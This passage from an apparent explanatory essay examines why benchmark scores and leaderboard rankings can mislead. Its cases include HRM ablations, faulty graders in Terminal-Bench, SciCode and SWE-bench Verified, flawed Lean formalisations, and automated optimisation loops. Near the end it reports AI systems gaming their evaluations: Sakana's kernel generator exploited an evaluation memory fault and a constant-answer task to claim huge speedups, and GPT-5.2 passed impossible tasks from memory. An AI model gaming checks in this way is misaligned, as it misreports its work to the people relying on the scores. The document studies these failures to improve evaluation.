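| Allow one pass of the outer loop instead of two | Falls by 13 points |
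| Allow one pass instead of eight | Falls by half |
| Always run 16 passes instead of using the halting rule | Changes by a few points |
| Remove 560 of the 960 training tasks | Falls from 41% to 31% |
| Make 300 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Hardly changes |

The outer loop contributed far more to HRM's accuracy than the hierarchy the model is named for. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) reports that the outer loop, called deep supervision, raised accuracy from 19% to 39%, while replacing an ordinary Transformer with the hierarchy raised it from 35.7% to 39.0%. ARC Prize found that the two designs performed about equally when each had only one pass, so the hierarchy added almost nothing without the loop.

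HRM's advantage may be even smaller than those three points, because Schürholt did not tune the Transformer's settings and HRM does more computation than a Transformer with the same number of parameters.

The loop also worked somewhat differently from its description. Its benefit came more from training than from letting the model think longer about a hard puzzle at test time. A model trained with 16 passes but allowed only one at test time still beat a model trained with one pass by more than 15 points, and extra passes at test time added less.

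ARC Prize also found that HRM never sees a task's example pairs when it answers. It receives only the new grid and a label identifying the task, so it must learn during training which rule belongs to which label. This is legitimate, because the training data include the example pairs of the test tasks but not the answers. However, it means that HRM learns most of what it knows about a task from that task's own examples. ARC Prize calls the ten-point drop after removing the other training tasks relatively small, although it is about three times the hierarchy's contribution.

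### The authors' case and later tests

The HRM team discussed the findings with ARC Prize and said they had once tried showing the model the example pairs directly. They said this worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles, but labels did much better on the small ARC set. ARC Prize did not repeat those experiments.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made their fuller case for the hierarchy in May 2026 with *HRM-Text*, which applied it to language. They trained models with about the same amount of computation and compared them on about ten standard measures. On DROP, a test of reading comprehension, HRM scored 82.2%. A Transformer that reuses its layers in a loop but lacks the two modules scored 76.2%, and the best ordinary Transformer, three times HRM's size, scored 77.0%.

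This time they also reported ablations. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, a new training recipe raised an ordinary Transformer's score from 40.6% to 53.2%, and switching to HRM raised it to 60.7%. With the old recipe, HRM led the Transformer by only three points. If these results hold, the hierarchy helps with language, but mostly when combined with the new recipe.

Outside tests have been less favorable for the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed its high-level module and doubled the layers of the low-level one. On Sudoku the simpler model did as well or slightly better, and training took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, also found that a Transformer with a single repeatedly updated state slightly beat HRM on Sudoku, while networks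 that did not refine their answers did much worse. The appendix of *Random Recursive Models* (2026) reports that deep supervision appears to be a main driver of performance on Sudoku and ARC-AGI-1.

Rodrigues and Kang tested the planner-and-worker explanation directly by altering the states of trained models. On Sudoku, the high-level state held the developing solution, and freezing the low-level state made almost no difference. On mazes, the low-level state held the route, and replacing it partway through with the low-level state from a different maze lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points. The modules play different roles, but those roles change with the task.

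Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Looped Models Done Right* that separate high and low states gave mixed or negative results in language models. This seems to contradict *HRM-Text*, but HRM gives each module its own parameters as well as its own state, so the two studies may not have tested the same thing. Whether the hierarchy helps language models is still in dispute.

### What an ablation can miss

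Jolicoeur-Martineau's work shows why an ablation doesn't settle whether an idea works. ARC Prize had found that the repeated updates inside each pass contributed little. Jolicoeur-Martineau accepted that this was true of HRM but suspected that the cause was poor training.

To save memory, HRM calculates its parameter changes from only the last two of the six state updates in a pass. This shortcut is justified if the states have settled by then. Wang and colleagues supported it with a graph of a model that ran seven cycles of seven low-level updates, but Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that their experiments used two cycles of two. Even in the longer run, the states had not fully settled.

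Jolicoeur-Martineau built a smaller model, the Tiny Recursive Model, and trained it through a whole cycle of updates instead of using HRM's shortcut. This raised accuracy on a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles from 56.5% to 87.4%. The new model used one network where HRM had two, and splitting it into two lowered accuracy to 82.4%. A version with 7 million parameters reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1, and the paper won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards.

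So the ablation correctly measured what the inner updates did for HRM as originally built, but provided little evidence of what they could do in a better design. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) soon gave the new model the same scrutiny in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, asking how much of its score came from the architecture and how much from extra computation at test time or task-specific knowledge.

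An ablation can test an explanation of a score only after someone has confirmed that the score is sound. Nobody had confirmed this when Asukabot0 ran an ablation on the Parameter Golf cache.

### Hidden details and weak baselines

The same problem had come up before in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. PPO, an algorithm published in 2017, became more popular than its predecessor TRPO and generally scored higher. Both limit how much the program's behavior can change in one update, but PPO uses a simpler rule called clipping, and this seemed to explain its success.

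In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues listed nine details in a standard PPO program that the PPO paper mentioned briefly or not at all, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. They then ran each algorithm with and without such details. These are the average rewards when training a simulated two-legged robot to walk.

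| Algorithm | Without the extra details | With the extra details |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 3,050 |
| PPO | 2,735 | 3,292 |

Without the implementation details, PPO was no better than TRPO. Adding them to PPO raised its score by 557 points, while the largest gap between the algorithms under equal conditions was 242 points. On a harder task with a simulated humanoid, TRPO with the details scored 1,030 and PPO scored 806. Researchers had usually compared PPO with the details to TRPO without them and credited the whole difference to the algorithm. In 2021, Andrychowicz and colleagues followed up by training about 250,000 programs to compare more than 50 such choices.

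A weak baseline can produce the same mistake without any hidden code. Metric learning trains a network to place similar pictures close together, so that a program can find, for example, other photographs of the same bird species. For several years, papers reported large gains, often more than double the accuracy of much older methods. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that many researchers had given their new method a stronger network than the old ones, or had tuned it on the test set.

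"A Metric Learning Reality Check" reran metric learning methods with the same network and gave each one 50 rounds of automatic search for good settings. It chose the settings on validation data and trained each final version ten times. Most of the reported gains over older methods disappeared. On the bird photographs, the methods scored between roughly 63% and 68%, and one of the best dated from 2006. The earlier scores could all have been accurate, but the older methods had not been given the same network and tuning.

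Huang and colleagues (2026) made a more careful comparison of two families of looped language models, Ouro and Huginn, using the same number of stored parameters and the same training data. They tried three learning rates and reported the best. The complete Huginn design beat Ouro on all ten benchmarks. However, one part of that design, which feeds the input back in at every step, lowered the score on a set of mathematics problems from 32.8% to 29.2%, although most readers would conclude from the overall result that every part helped. Moving the loop to the middle of the network had raised the same score from 20.8% to 32.8%, which more than offset the loss.

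### When the paper and the code disagree

A correct score can support a wrong explanation when the paper describes a different method from the one that produced the score. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SCICOQA*, collected 81 real examples of such mismatches from complaints on GitHub and published attempts to reproduce papers. In just over half, the code did something different from what the paper described. In the rest, either the paper or the code left out an important step.

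In one example, a paper describes a layer that multiplies its input by a learned number and adds another. In the code, a function first squeezes both numbers into the range from 0 to 1, so the layer can only shrink the signal and add to it. Someone who built the layer from the paper's description would get a different network.

HRM contains a milder example. Wang and colleagues describe a rule for when the model should stop reasoning. Ge and colleagues found that the released code uses the rule in training but almost always runs the maximum number of steps in evaluation. They also tried the rule in evaluation, but running every step worked best.

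The 81 examples can't show how common such mismatches are, because they come from papers that someone had already complained about or tried to reproduce. Baumgärtner and Gurevych also exclude plain bugs and differences in default settings that a user can override. To test whether AI could find the mismatches, they added 530 artificial ones and gave 21 language models the papers and code. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, found 45.7% of the real mismatches and 71.3% of the artificial ones. Newer models may do better. But the test may have been easier than real checking, because the researchers kept only the real examples that GPT-5 could confirm when told where to look.

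### Why the score may not move

A mismatch between a paper and its code doesn't affect the published score, because the score came from running the code. The mismatch can affect a score only when someone implements the method from the paper's description, and even then the effect may be too small to notice.

Suppose Team D's paper gives a learning rate of 0.001, but its program used 0.002. Accuracy usually changes slowly near the best setting, like height near the top of a hill. Say that the best rate is about 0.0014, halfway between the two in terms of doublings, and that accuracy falls by 0.2 points times the square of the number of doublings away from it. Each rate is half a doubling away, so each loses

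0.2 × 0.5² = 0.05 points.

A laboratory that follows the paper will get the same accuracy as one that runs the code. Chance differences between training runs would hide even a much larger gap.

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, write this down as a formula. They describe a measured score Y as

Y = μ + D + ε,

where μ is the average score of the experiment as the paper specifies it, D is the shift caused by departing from that specification, and ε is random variation. Repeating the run many times averages out ε but leaves D untouched. If D is close to zero, the score matches although the experiment was a different one.

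Their test for a match shows how large D can be. Five people run each experiment independently, and a published score passes if it differs from their average by no more than 3.04 times the standard deviation of the five results, or 1% of the average if that is larger. For an average of 94.5%, the 1% rule alone allows a difference of 0.945 points, more than three times Team D's lead over Team C. A departure from the paper could therefore account for the whole lead, and the score would still pass.

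Comparing a new number with the published one requires some tolerance, because a strict limit would wrongly reject many honest results. With that tolerance, 70.3% of 1,463 results from 36 recent papers matched. Another 12.5% ran but gave a different number, which could have several causes, including a mismatch between paper and code. When the paper and code conflict, the researchers follow the paper and record the conflict. They also have a separate AI agent examine the logs and code behind each new number, because a close match does not prove that anyone ran the intended experiment.

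### Is a working system enough?

Many engineers would reply that none of this matters if the system works. Someone who downloads Team D's program to sort animal pictures doesn't need the explanation, and she can test the program on her own pictures.

The argument is sound as long as the engineer uses the system under the conditions of the test. HRM shows what can go wrong under other conditions. Wang and colleagues present it as a step toward "general-purpose reasoning systems", so an engineer might expect to give it a new puzzle and get an answer. But HRM can answer only puzzles whose labels it saw in training, so each new puzzle requires training again, which is why ARC Prize's run on 100 tasks took more than nine hours. The score of 32% is correct but does not show this. An engineer may also spend time training parts that do nothing, such as a second module that more than doubles the training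 time.

A researcher relies on the explanation much more, because it tells her what to try next. If she believes the hierarchy produced HRM's score, she might add a third level or study the brain for better ways to connect the modules. If she believes the outer loop did, she will work on the loop and may drop the hierarchy, as Jolicoeur-Martineau did. The score is correct in either case, but she may waste a year if her explanation is wrong.

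Defenders of working systems can fairly argue that the HRM case ended well. The HRM team released its code, and ARC Prize published its analysis on August 15, 2025, less than ten weeks after the paper. Within months, the criticism had led to a smaller and better model. A correct explanation with unreleased code would probably have helped the field less. But the released code made the correction possible, and the team could have run the experiment that exposed the problem before publication, since it only required putting an ordinary Transformer of the same size inside the same loop.

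## What happens when the shared scoring code is wrong?

The gzip tie rule and the Parameter Golf caches were faults in the entrants' own code, and outsiders could find them by comparing entries. A fault in the benchmark's scoring program or answer key is harder to notice, because it affects every entry and none looks odd beside the rest.

Suppose the laboratory behind the invented animal contest mislabeled 500 of its 10,000 test pictures. Every good system would lose about five points. An outsider who doubts Team D's score and rebuilds its system from the paper will get nearly the same score, because the rebuilt system is scored against the same answer key. Re-execution will also produce the same number, as will a referee's check that uses the laboratory's files. Someone has to read those files to find the fault, and people who doubt Team D have no particular reason to.

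Anyone who wants to know how good the systems are gets a wrong answer from this contest. Someone who only wants to know which system is best may still get the right one. Suppose Team C is truly better than Team B by g points, and the fault takes c points from Team C and b points from Team B. Team B comes out ahead only if

c − b > g.

A scoring error that lowers both Team B's and Team C's scores by thirty points doesn't change their order, but one that lowers only Team C's score by one point puts it behind Team B if Team C's true lead is half a point.

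### Terminal-Bench before and after repair

Terminal-Bench tests agents on jobs done by typing commands on a computer. Each of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 has a written instruction, a prepared machine, a reference solution, a grading program, and limits on time and memory. Before releasing version 2.0, its makers reviewed the tasks by hand, audited them with language models, and tried to trick the graders. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks.

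*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combined those reports with a new audit. AI agents gathered evidence on each task and proposed repairs, a script reran the reference solution to see whether it still passed, and human maintainers decided what to change. They repaired 28 tasks, nearly a third of the benchmark, and some had more than one fault. In 57% of the repaired tasks, the grading program and the instruction disagreed. In 43%, something outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a web page, had changed since the release. In 29%, the limits were too tight. One task's instruction asked for PostgreSQL, a database system, while its tests expected code for a different one (Terminal-Bench, 2026).

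Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on both versions, and most scored higher on the repaired one. Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, 12.1 points, and climbed three places in the ranking. No agent moved more than three places. The two weakest agents lost points, partly because some repairs made the tests stricter.

The order of the 19 agents hardly changed by the usual measure, Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If d is the difference between an agent's places in the two tables and n is the number of agents, then

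correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n³ − n).

The rank correlation was 0.958, with a 95% interval from 0.881 to 0.979. For 19 agents, this means that the squared differences in rank add up to about 48, the total that twelve agents moving two places each would produce. Even with a correlation this high, many agents can swap places with others close to them in the ranking, and a claim to the state of the art is usually a claim to rank above close competitors.

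The faults lowered strong agents' scores more than weak agents' scores. Nineteen of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, and strong agents had been producing valid solutions that the graders rejected, while weak agents would have failed those tasks anyway. On five of the repaired tasks, the pass rate rose from 15% or less to over 50%. But a fault that takes more points from strong entrants than from weak ones mostly narrows the gaps between their scores. In the inequality, c is larger than b, but usually not by more than g.

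Time limits affect agents more unevenly. An agent is a language model plus a harness, the program that gives the model its tools. More than half of all failed attempts on the repaired version ended because time ran out. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the model, OpenAI's own harness, Codex, scored about 20 points higher than another harness, Terminus-2. Most of that gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long. A reader of the leaderboard would probably have mistaken a difference in speed for a difference in ability, even though nobody had made an error.

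A single bug in shared grading code can also affect several tasks. Buchanan and colleagues applied their audit to 34 tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 other benchmarks. Two such bugs affected 13 of the tasks. One grader ran each submitted program twice, and the other mishandled special characters.

### The shoe, the bottle and the fan

Researchers often test robot-control models in simulation. A model receives camera images and an instruction, such as to pick up a shoe and place it on a mat. A program called a checker reads the positions of the objects and decides whether the robot succeeded. These models are slow, so researchers speed them up by approximating some of their calculations, without further training. An approximation should at best do about as well as the original, yet some accelerated versions scored higher.

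In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) treated those gains as a warning sign. They plotted each object's path against the region the checker accepted, watched videos where something looked wrong, and read the code. Across seven benchmarks they found 22 bugs and four design weaknesses. The table compares the original model with an accelerated version on four tasks, before and after the corrections to the benchmark.

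| Task | Original model, before | Original model, after | Accelerated version, before | Accelerated version, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial-Task | 0.4% | 53.2% | 0.4% | 52.8% |
| Place Shoe | 65% | 74% | 68% | 69% |
| Put Bottles Dustbin | 24% | 24% | 26% | 22% |
| Place Fan | 40% | 38% | 61% | 33% |

The most dramatic change was on Spatial-Task, where Chen and colleagues report that the original model moved from last place to first. But all four systems in the comparison rose together, from between 0.4% and 0.6% to between 52.2% and 53.2%. The benchmark's scores are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 attempts per system. If so, last place before the fix meant two successes instead of three, and first place afterward was a lead of at most one percentage point, well within chance. Because the fault affected every system alike, correcting it gives almost no evidence about which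 system is better. One bug in the benchmark would have this effect, because the checker required a stove to be off after the robot was instructed to turn it on.

On Place Shoe, the fault lowered the original model's score more than the accelerated version's. The instruction does not say which way the toe should point, but the checker accepted only the direction used in the training demonstrations. In the example that Chen and colleagues show, the accelerated version copied that direction, while the original model put the shoe on the mat facing the other way and failed. Accepting both directions raised the original model's score by nine points and the accelerated version's by one. If each score comes from about a hundred attempts, as the whole-number percentages suggest, the new five-point lead could still be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for nine extra successes against one.

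The other two tasks had design weaknesses that helped the accelerated versions. In Put Bottles Dustbin, one accelerated version knocked the bottle off the table without ever grasping it, the bottle rolled into the accepted region, and the checker counted a success. In Place Fan, the simulated fan had an unrealistic mass. Correcting it lowered the accelerated version's score by 28 points and the original model's by two. The same benchmark gives many objects a default mass of 10 grams, and one hammer weighs 1 gram.

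The systems in this study were all versions of one model, so the true gaps between them are probably small, as on any crowded leaderboard. A scoring error that affects some systems slightly more than others is enough to change their ranking.

### Same predictions, different scores

A chemist can identify an unknown molecule by breaking it into fragments, weighing them in a mass spectrometer, and working out which molecule would produce them. MassSpecGym is a benchmark for programs that do this. Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues, some of whom had built the benchmark, examined 26 papers that reported results on it during its first year. They found problems with the evaluation in at least 18 (*MassSpecGym in the Wild*, 2026).

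One problem was that people computed the same metric in different ways. Accuracy, for instance, depends on what counts as the right molecule. A standard 27-character code identifies each molecule, and its first 14 characters record which atoms are joined to which. The full code also distinguishes molecules that differ only in how their atoms are arranged in space, which the fragments often cannot reveal. On the task of proposing a molecule from scratch, the same predictions from the leading system, FRIGID, score 9.05% if the first 14 characters have to match and 4.97% if all 27 do. A simpler version of FRIGID scores 8.21% under the looser rule, so a table that mixed the two rules could put the simpler version ahead.

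Another metric measures how far a wrong guess is from the right molecule. Calculating this distance exactly is slow, so programs do so only up to a chosen limit. Raising that limit from 15 to 100 increases FRIGID's average distance from 12.6 to 38.0, where lower is better. The benchmark lists 21.1 for randomly generated molecules, so FRIGID, the best system, could look worse than random guessing if only its score used the higher limit. Some published results used a limit of 100.

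The ranking of methods is much more stable when everyone uses the same scoring rule. After correcting the scores for this task, Liu and colleagues found that the ranking stayed much the same.

A fault in the test data did more damage in a second task, in which a program picks the right molecule from a list of candidates. The benchmark writes each molecule as a string of characters. The correct answers came from different databases than the decoys and often followed different spelling conventions. A classifier that never saw a spectrum therefore picked the right molecule by its spelling 99.66% of the time. After Liu and colleagues rewrote all the strings in one style, it scored 8.20%. A system that used the spectra fell from 82.41% to 6.70%. The best valid result in their table was 40.31%, and programs that don't read the strings as text presumably gained nothing from the fault. Here c and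 b differed by so much that no realistic gap in ability could have kept the ranking correct.

A scoring rule can determine the order of a leaderboard even when it is programmed correctly. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, studied three benchmarks that test how well agents make existing software run faster. Eight entries appear on the leaderboards of both GSO and SWE-fficiency, two of the three, and the leaderboards order 9 of the 28 possible pairs differently. Some of the difference comes from the benchmarks using different tasks. But SWE-fficiency's rule also penalizes poor results so heavily that an entry's ten worst tasks account for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in its score. When the researchers limited the penalty, six of the eight entries changed places.

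They also reran the benchmarks' reference solutions on four kinds of cloud machine. In the third benchmark, SWE-Perf, only 11 of 140 reference solutions met the benchmark's own standard for a real speedup in every run. The median solution changed the running time by 0.03%, so whether a solution counted as faster could easily depend on measurement noise.

### Tests that reject right answers

SciCode tests models on writing programs for research problems in physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology and materials science. Each problem has several steps, and a model gets credit for the problem only if every step passes. If faulty tests reject one correct step in ten, a correct program passes a five-step problem only 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the time.

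By mid-2026 the best models were all solving around 60% of SciCode's steps, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had only tied its predecessor. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) suspected that the benchmark was at fault. For each of the 65 test problems, an expert worked out the science again and compared it with the official answers and tests, and a second reviewer rechecked each fault. They found 263 defects, 192 of which caused the tests to reject correct programs. Someone without specialist knowledge could have recognized only 42 of those 192. In one, a standard method for factoring a matrix allows either sign in the last column, but only one sign matched the official answer, and the problem didn't specify which.

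They dropped one problem that had no unique answer, repaired the rest, and ran twelve models on both versions.

| | Original SciCode | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Steps passed | 45–60% | 84–98% |
| Whole problems passed | 9–27% | 69–92% |

The benchmark had made every model look far worse than it was. Some of the gain may come from easier questions, since many repairs add details that the original left out. Hu and colleagues respond that they added only what a problem needs to have one right answer.

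Repairing the scoring code changed the ranking considerably. The Spearman correlation between the twelve models' scores before and after the repair is only about 0.3 on whole problems, and about the same on steps. ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first to sixth on whole problems, and Kimi K3 fell from first to tenth on steps, while the two weakest models kept their places. Every model had faced the same faulty tests, but a model could pass some of them by happening to choose the convention that the official answer used. The faults had also pushed the scores so close together that luck could decide the order. Seed 2.1 Pro had originally solved 17 problems and the next model 16. Most of the scores come from single runs, so chance probably also explains part of the movement after the repair.

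OpenAI found similar faults in SWE-bench Verified, which had been the standard test of coding agents. In each of its 500 problems, a model has to fix a reported bug in an open-source project so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI had assembled the set in 2024 after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and asked other developers to do the same, giving its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

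The audit covered 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests tried to load a function by a name that the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that were not in the description, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

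Those percentages apply only to the hard problems that OpenAI chose, so they don't show that most of the benchmark was faulty. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16.4% of all 500. If all 82 were impossible, an honest solver could score at most 83.6%, and the record at the time was 80.9%.

Some models could pass the impossible problems by remembering the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its staff judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which release had introduced it. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory. The faulty tests therefore hurt a model less if its training data contained more of the solutions, and uneven faults like this change rankings. OpenAI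 competes on these leaderboards, and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that a contaminated benchmark can inflate its rivals' scores. But OpenAI published examples that anyone can check, including one from its own model.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement. It later audited that benchmark in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and withdrew the recommendation. An automated pipeline, with a human making the final judgment, flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate group of engineers flagged 249. The best pass rate had reached 80.3% by then, or about 587 tasks. By the engineers' count only 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix would pass. For others, a strong model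 may have guessed or remembered the missing details.

### What a Lean proof certifies

Lean is a proof assistant, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. A Lean benchmark is a list of statements, and a system scores a point for each one it proves. Lean's kernel checks each proof and accepts it only if it establishes the statement from Lean's rules and any axioms it uses. Axioms are claims that Lean accepts without proof, so a careful referee also checks which ones a proof relies on. Nobody then has to read the proof, trust the system that wrote it or ask how it was trained. This is the strongest kind of score, and people often call such benchmarks self-verifying.

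The kernel's guarantee covers only the formal statement. A person or, often, a language model first has to translate an ordinary mathematical problem into that statement, and the kernel does not check whether the translation is right. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, June 2026) reports several ways that translations go wrong in five widely used Lean benchmarks.

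Some faults come from Lean's conventions for arithmetic. For the natural numbers, which have no negatives, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, and it also defines division by zero as 0. A translator who overlooks these rules can write a statement that looks like the original problem but means something else. Other translations omit part of the problem. One problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but its Lean version includes only the inequality, which makes it easier.

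A translation can also make a theorem true only because its assumptions are impossible. An early version of one CombiBench problem assumed that a pattern did not repeat with any period shorter than N. The translator had forgotten that Lean's definition counts zero as a period, and every pattern repeats with period zero, so the assumption could never hold. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so a prover could get the point without doing the intended mathematics.

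Sometimes the original problem is wrong before anyone translates it. A problem in ProverBench gives the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy by the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u stands for y − 2x. For n = 1, this gives x = 2 and u = 1, so y = 5. The left side of the equation is then 28 and the right side is 40. The original formula has x and u swapped.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search for such faults and ran them on 13 versions of the five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The programs reported 4,833 possible faults and proved 398 of them, for example by finding numbers for which a supposed theorem is false. Several versions contain the same problems, and many of the unproved reports may be harmless, so these counts are not error rates. Of the 398 proved faults, 199 are uses of an axiom or of a placeholder for a missing proof in ProverBench.

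To see the effect on scores, the researchers took 20 problems with proven faults and corrected them by hand. Two provers had solved none of the originals, which were impossible. One solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Faults of this kind lower scores, and they lower a strong prover's score more than a weak one's, as on Terminal-Bench. Translations that are too easy raise scores, and pass rates fell when the researchers tested provers on a corrected version of another benchmark, ProofNet. Both kinds of fault can occur in the same benchmark and partly cancel, so an accurate-looking average is not much evidence that the statements are right.

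Comparing published scores is harder still because people have repaired the same benchmark separately. At least five versions of miniF2F, a set of competition problems, are in wide use, and papers often do not say which one they used. A score may therefore be higher only because the version was easier.

The software around the kernel can fail too. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean let a command report success without producing a kernel-checked theorem. At least three proofs that DeepSeek had claimed for its prover relied on this bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, and the Lean community has released a stricter checking program that also limits which axioms a proof may use.

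Even with these faults, Lean leaves much less for a person to check than an ordinary benchmark does. A person needs to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, not the proof or the program that found it. Reading them takes mathematical skill, however, and AI reviewers do not yet replace human ones. On 92 problems that included known faults, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the faults, but about three in four of its alarms were false. Newer models may do better, and researchers are now testing them. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) tests whether a model can tell if a Lean statement faithfully expresses a mathematical claim. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers had an AI compare each Lean statement with the published paper and look for "subtle errors", including in the definitions.

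A proof can also reveal that a problem was stated incorrectly. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, a prover built by the company Harmonic, proved the Lean version of problem 124 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That version was weaker than the question Erdős had meant to ask, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

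## What changes when AI agents write the code and pursue the score?

In most of the cases so far, a person chose what to try next and could have read the code before publishing a score. An automated research loop can run without a person doing either. An AI agent changes a program, runs it, keeps the change only if the score improves, and starts again. Unless somebody adds another check, the score is the only test the code has to pass.

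### A hundred experiments a night

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a small loop of this kind, called autoresearch, in March 2026. The agent starts with a working program that trains a small language model. It edits the program, trains for exactly five minutes and measures bits per byte on validation text, the same kind of score Parameter Golf used. The agent then "checks if the result improved, keeps or discards, and repeats" (Karpathy, quoted by turab45 in *karpathy/autoresearch*). It can run about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred overnight. Fortune (2026) reported that in one two-day run the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, it trained 11% faster.

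The test on a larger model was valuable because the loop keeps any change that raises the score, even if the change is a mistake. Suppose one in a hundred of the 700 changes had contained such a mistake. The loop would have discarded hundreds of useless changes but kept all seven faulty ones, which would have been more than a third of the 20 that remained. A mistake that only helped in five-minute runs of a tiny model would probably not have helped the larger one. But a fault in the scoring program could still have raised the larger model's score if Karpathy used the same program for both.

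### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, had shown in February 2025 how badly such a loop can go wrong. Its system wrote kernels, small programs that run on a graphics chip. Engineers write them in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. PyTorch includes general-purpose kernels for common operations. Specialists can often write a faster one for a particular job, but they are scarce.

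In the loop described in *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), language models translated a PyTorch operation into a kernel and then proposed faster versions, four at a time. The evaluation code compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and timed it. The loop then gave the models up to five kernels that had passed, ordered from slowest to fastest, and prompted them to write better ones. It also stored successful kernels in an archive, as examples for later tasks.

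Sakana ran the system on KernelBench, a set of 250 PyTorch operations, and measured speedup as PyTorch's running time divided by the kernel's. The new kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch on 186 tasks, where the median speedup was 1.52. A few kernels were more than 50 times faster, and the company advertised speedups of 10 to 100 times on common operations.

Sakana had released the kernels, so outside users could test them. Within a day, they found that one kernel listed as about 150 times faster than PyTorch was about three times slower. Lange and colleagues credit a user called main_horse with helping to identify the cause, a fault in how the evaluation code handled memory. In the affected cases, a kernel could pass without a real check of its answer, so it could finish very quickly without computing the right one. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, wrote that the system had in effect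 graded its own work.

*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reprinted a statement in which Sakana apologized for its "oversight". Sakana said the memory fault occurred in "a number of cases" and that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. In the revised paper, the fault affects "a small percentage of cases". The article's original version, written before the apology, reports that Sakana had already discarded some early results because the system had reused output from an earlier PyTorch run. So the company had caught one trick of this kind before the launch and still published speedups that nobody had timed independently.

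Readers also had reason to doubt the largest speedups without opening any code. Six days before Sakana's launch, *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), from METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, had reported results on KernelBench. The best single model sped up the code by 1.81 times, and taking the best kernel from any model on each task gave 2.01 times. Sakana's median was consistent with those results, but a few absurd values would hardly move a median. A speedup of 150 times was far outside that range, and by Twyman's law, a figure that surprising is usually wrong.

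### Repairing the benchmark

Fixing the memory fault did not make the biggest speedups trustworthy. Sakana's follow-up that September, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports an average speedup of 3.13 for an improved system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average fell to 1.49 after the researchers removed the tasks they judged faulty.

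Their list contains more than 80 of the 200 tasks. One is multiplication by a diagonal matrix, the source of one of February's largest claims. The kernel does the right calculation, but the PyTorch baseline was needlessly slow. The list also includes the tasks for all four kernels that the February paper highlighted from KernelBench's middle level. One of those four tasks has the same right answer for every input, and a kernel that simply returned that answer appeared to be 124 times faster. Lange and colleagues wrote in February that they checked their top kernels for accuracy over a range of inputs, but a kernel like that would pass because its answer is always correct.

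The replacement benchmark runs each kernel on several kinds of input, times it in more than one way, and uses operations from real networks. The best kernels there were about 2.5 times faster than PyTorch, though on some simple operations the advantage shrank for input sizes the loop had not optimized for. Language models also checked each kernel before it reached the hardware. On test sets in which half the kernels were wrong, their judgments of numerical correctness were right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

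METR dropped 43 KernelBench tasks from its study, but *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's own developers at Stanford, repaired most faulty tasks and replaced only those it could not fix. It enlarged many tasks that had finished in microseconds, because launching the kernel had taken much longer than the computation itself. The update also adds an option for more varied random inputs and a guideline for spotting impossible speeds.

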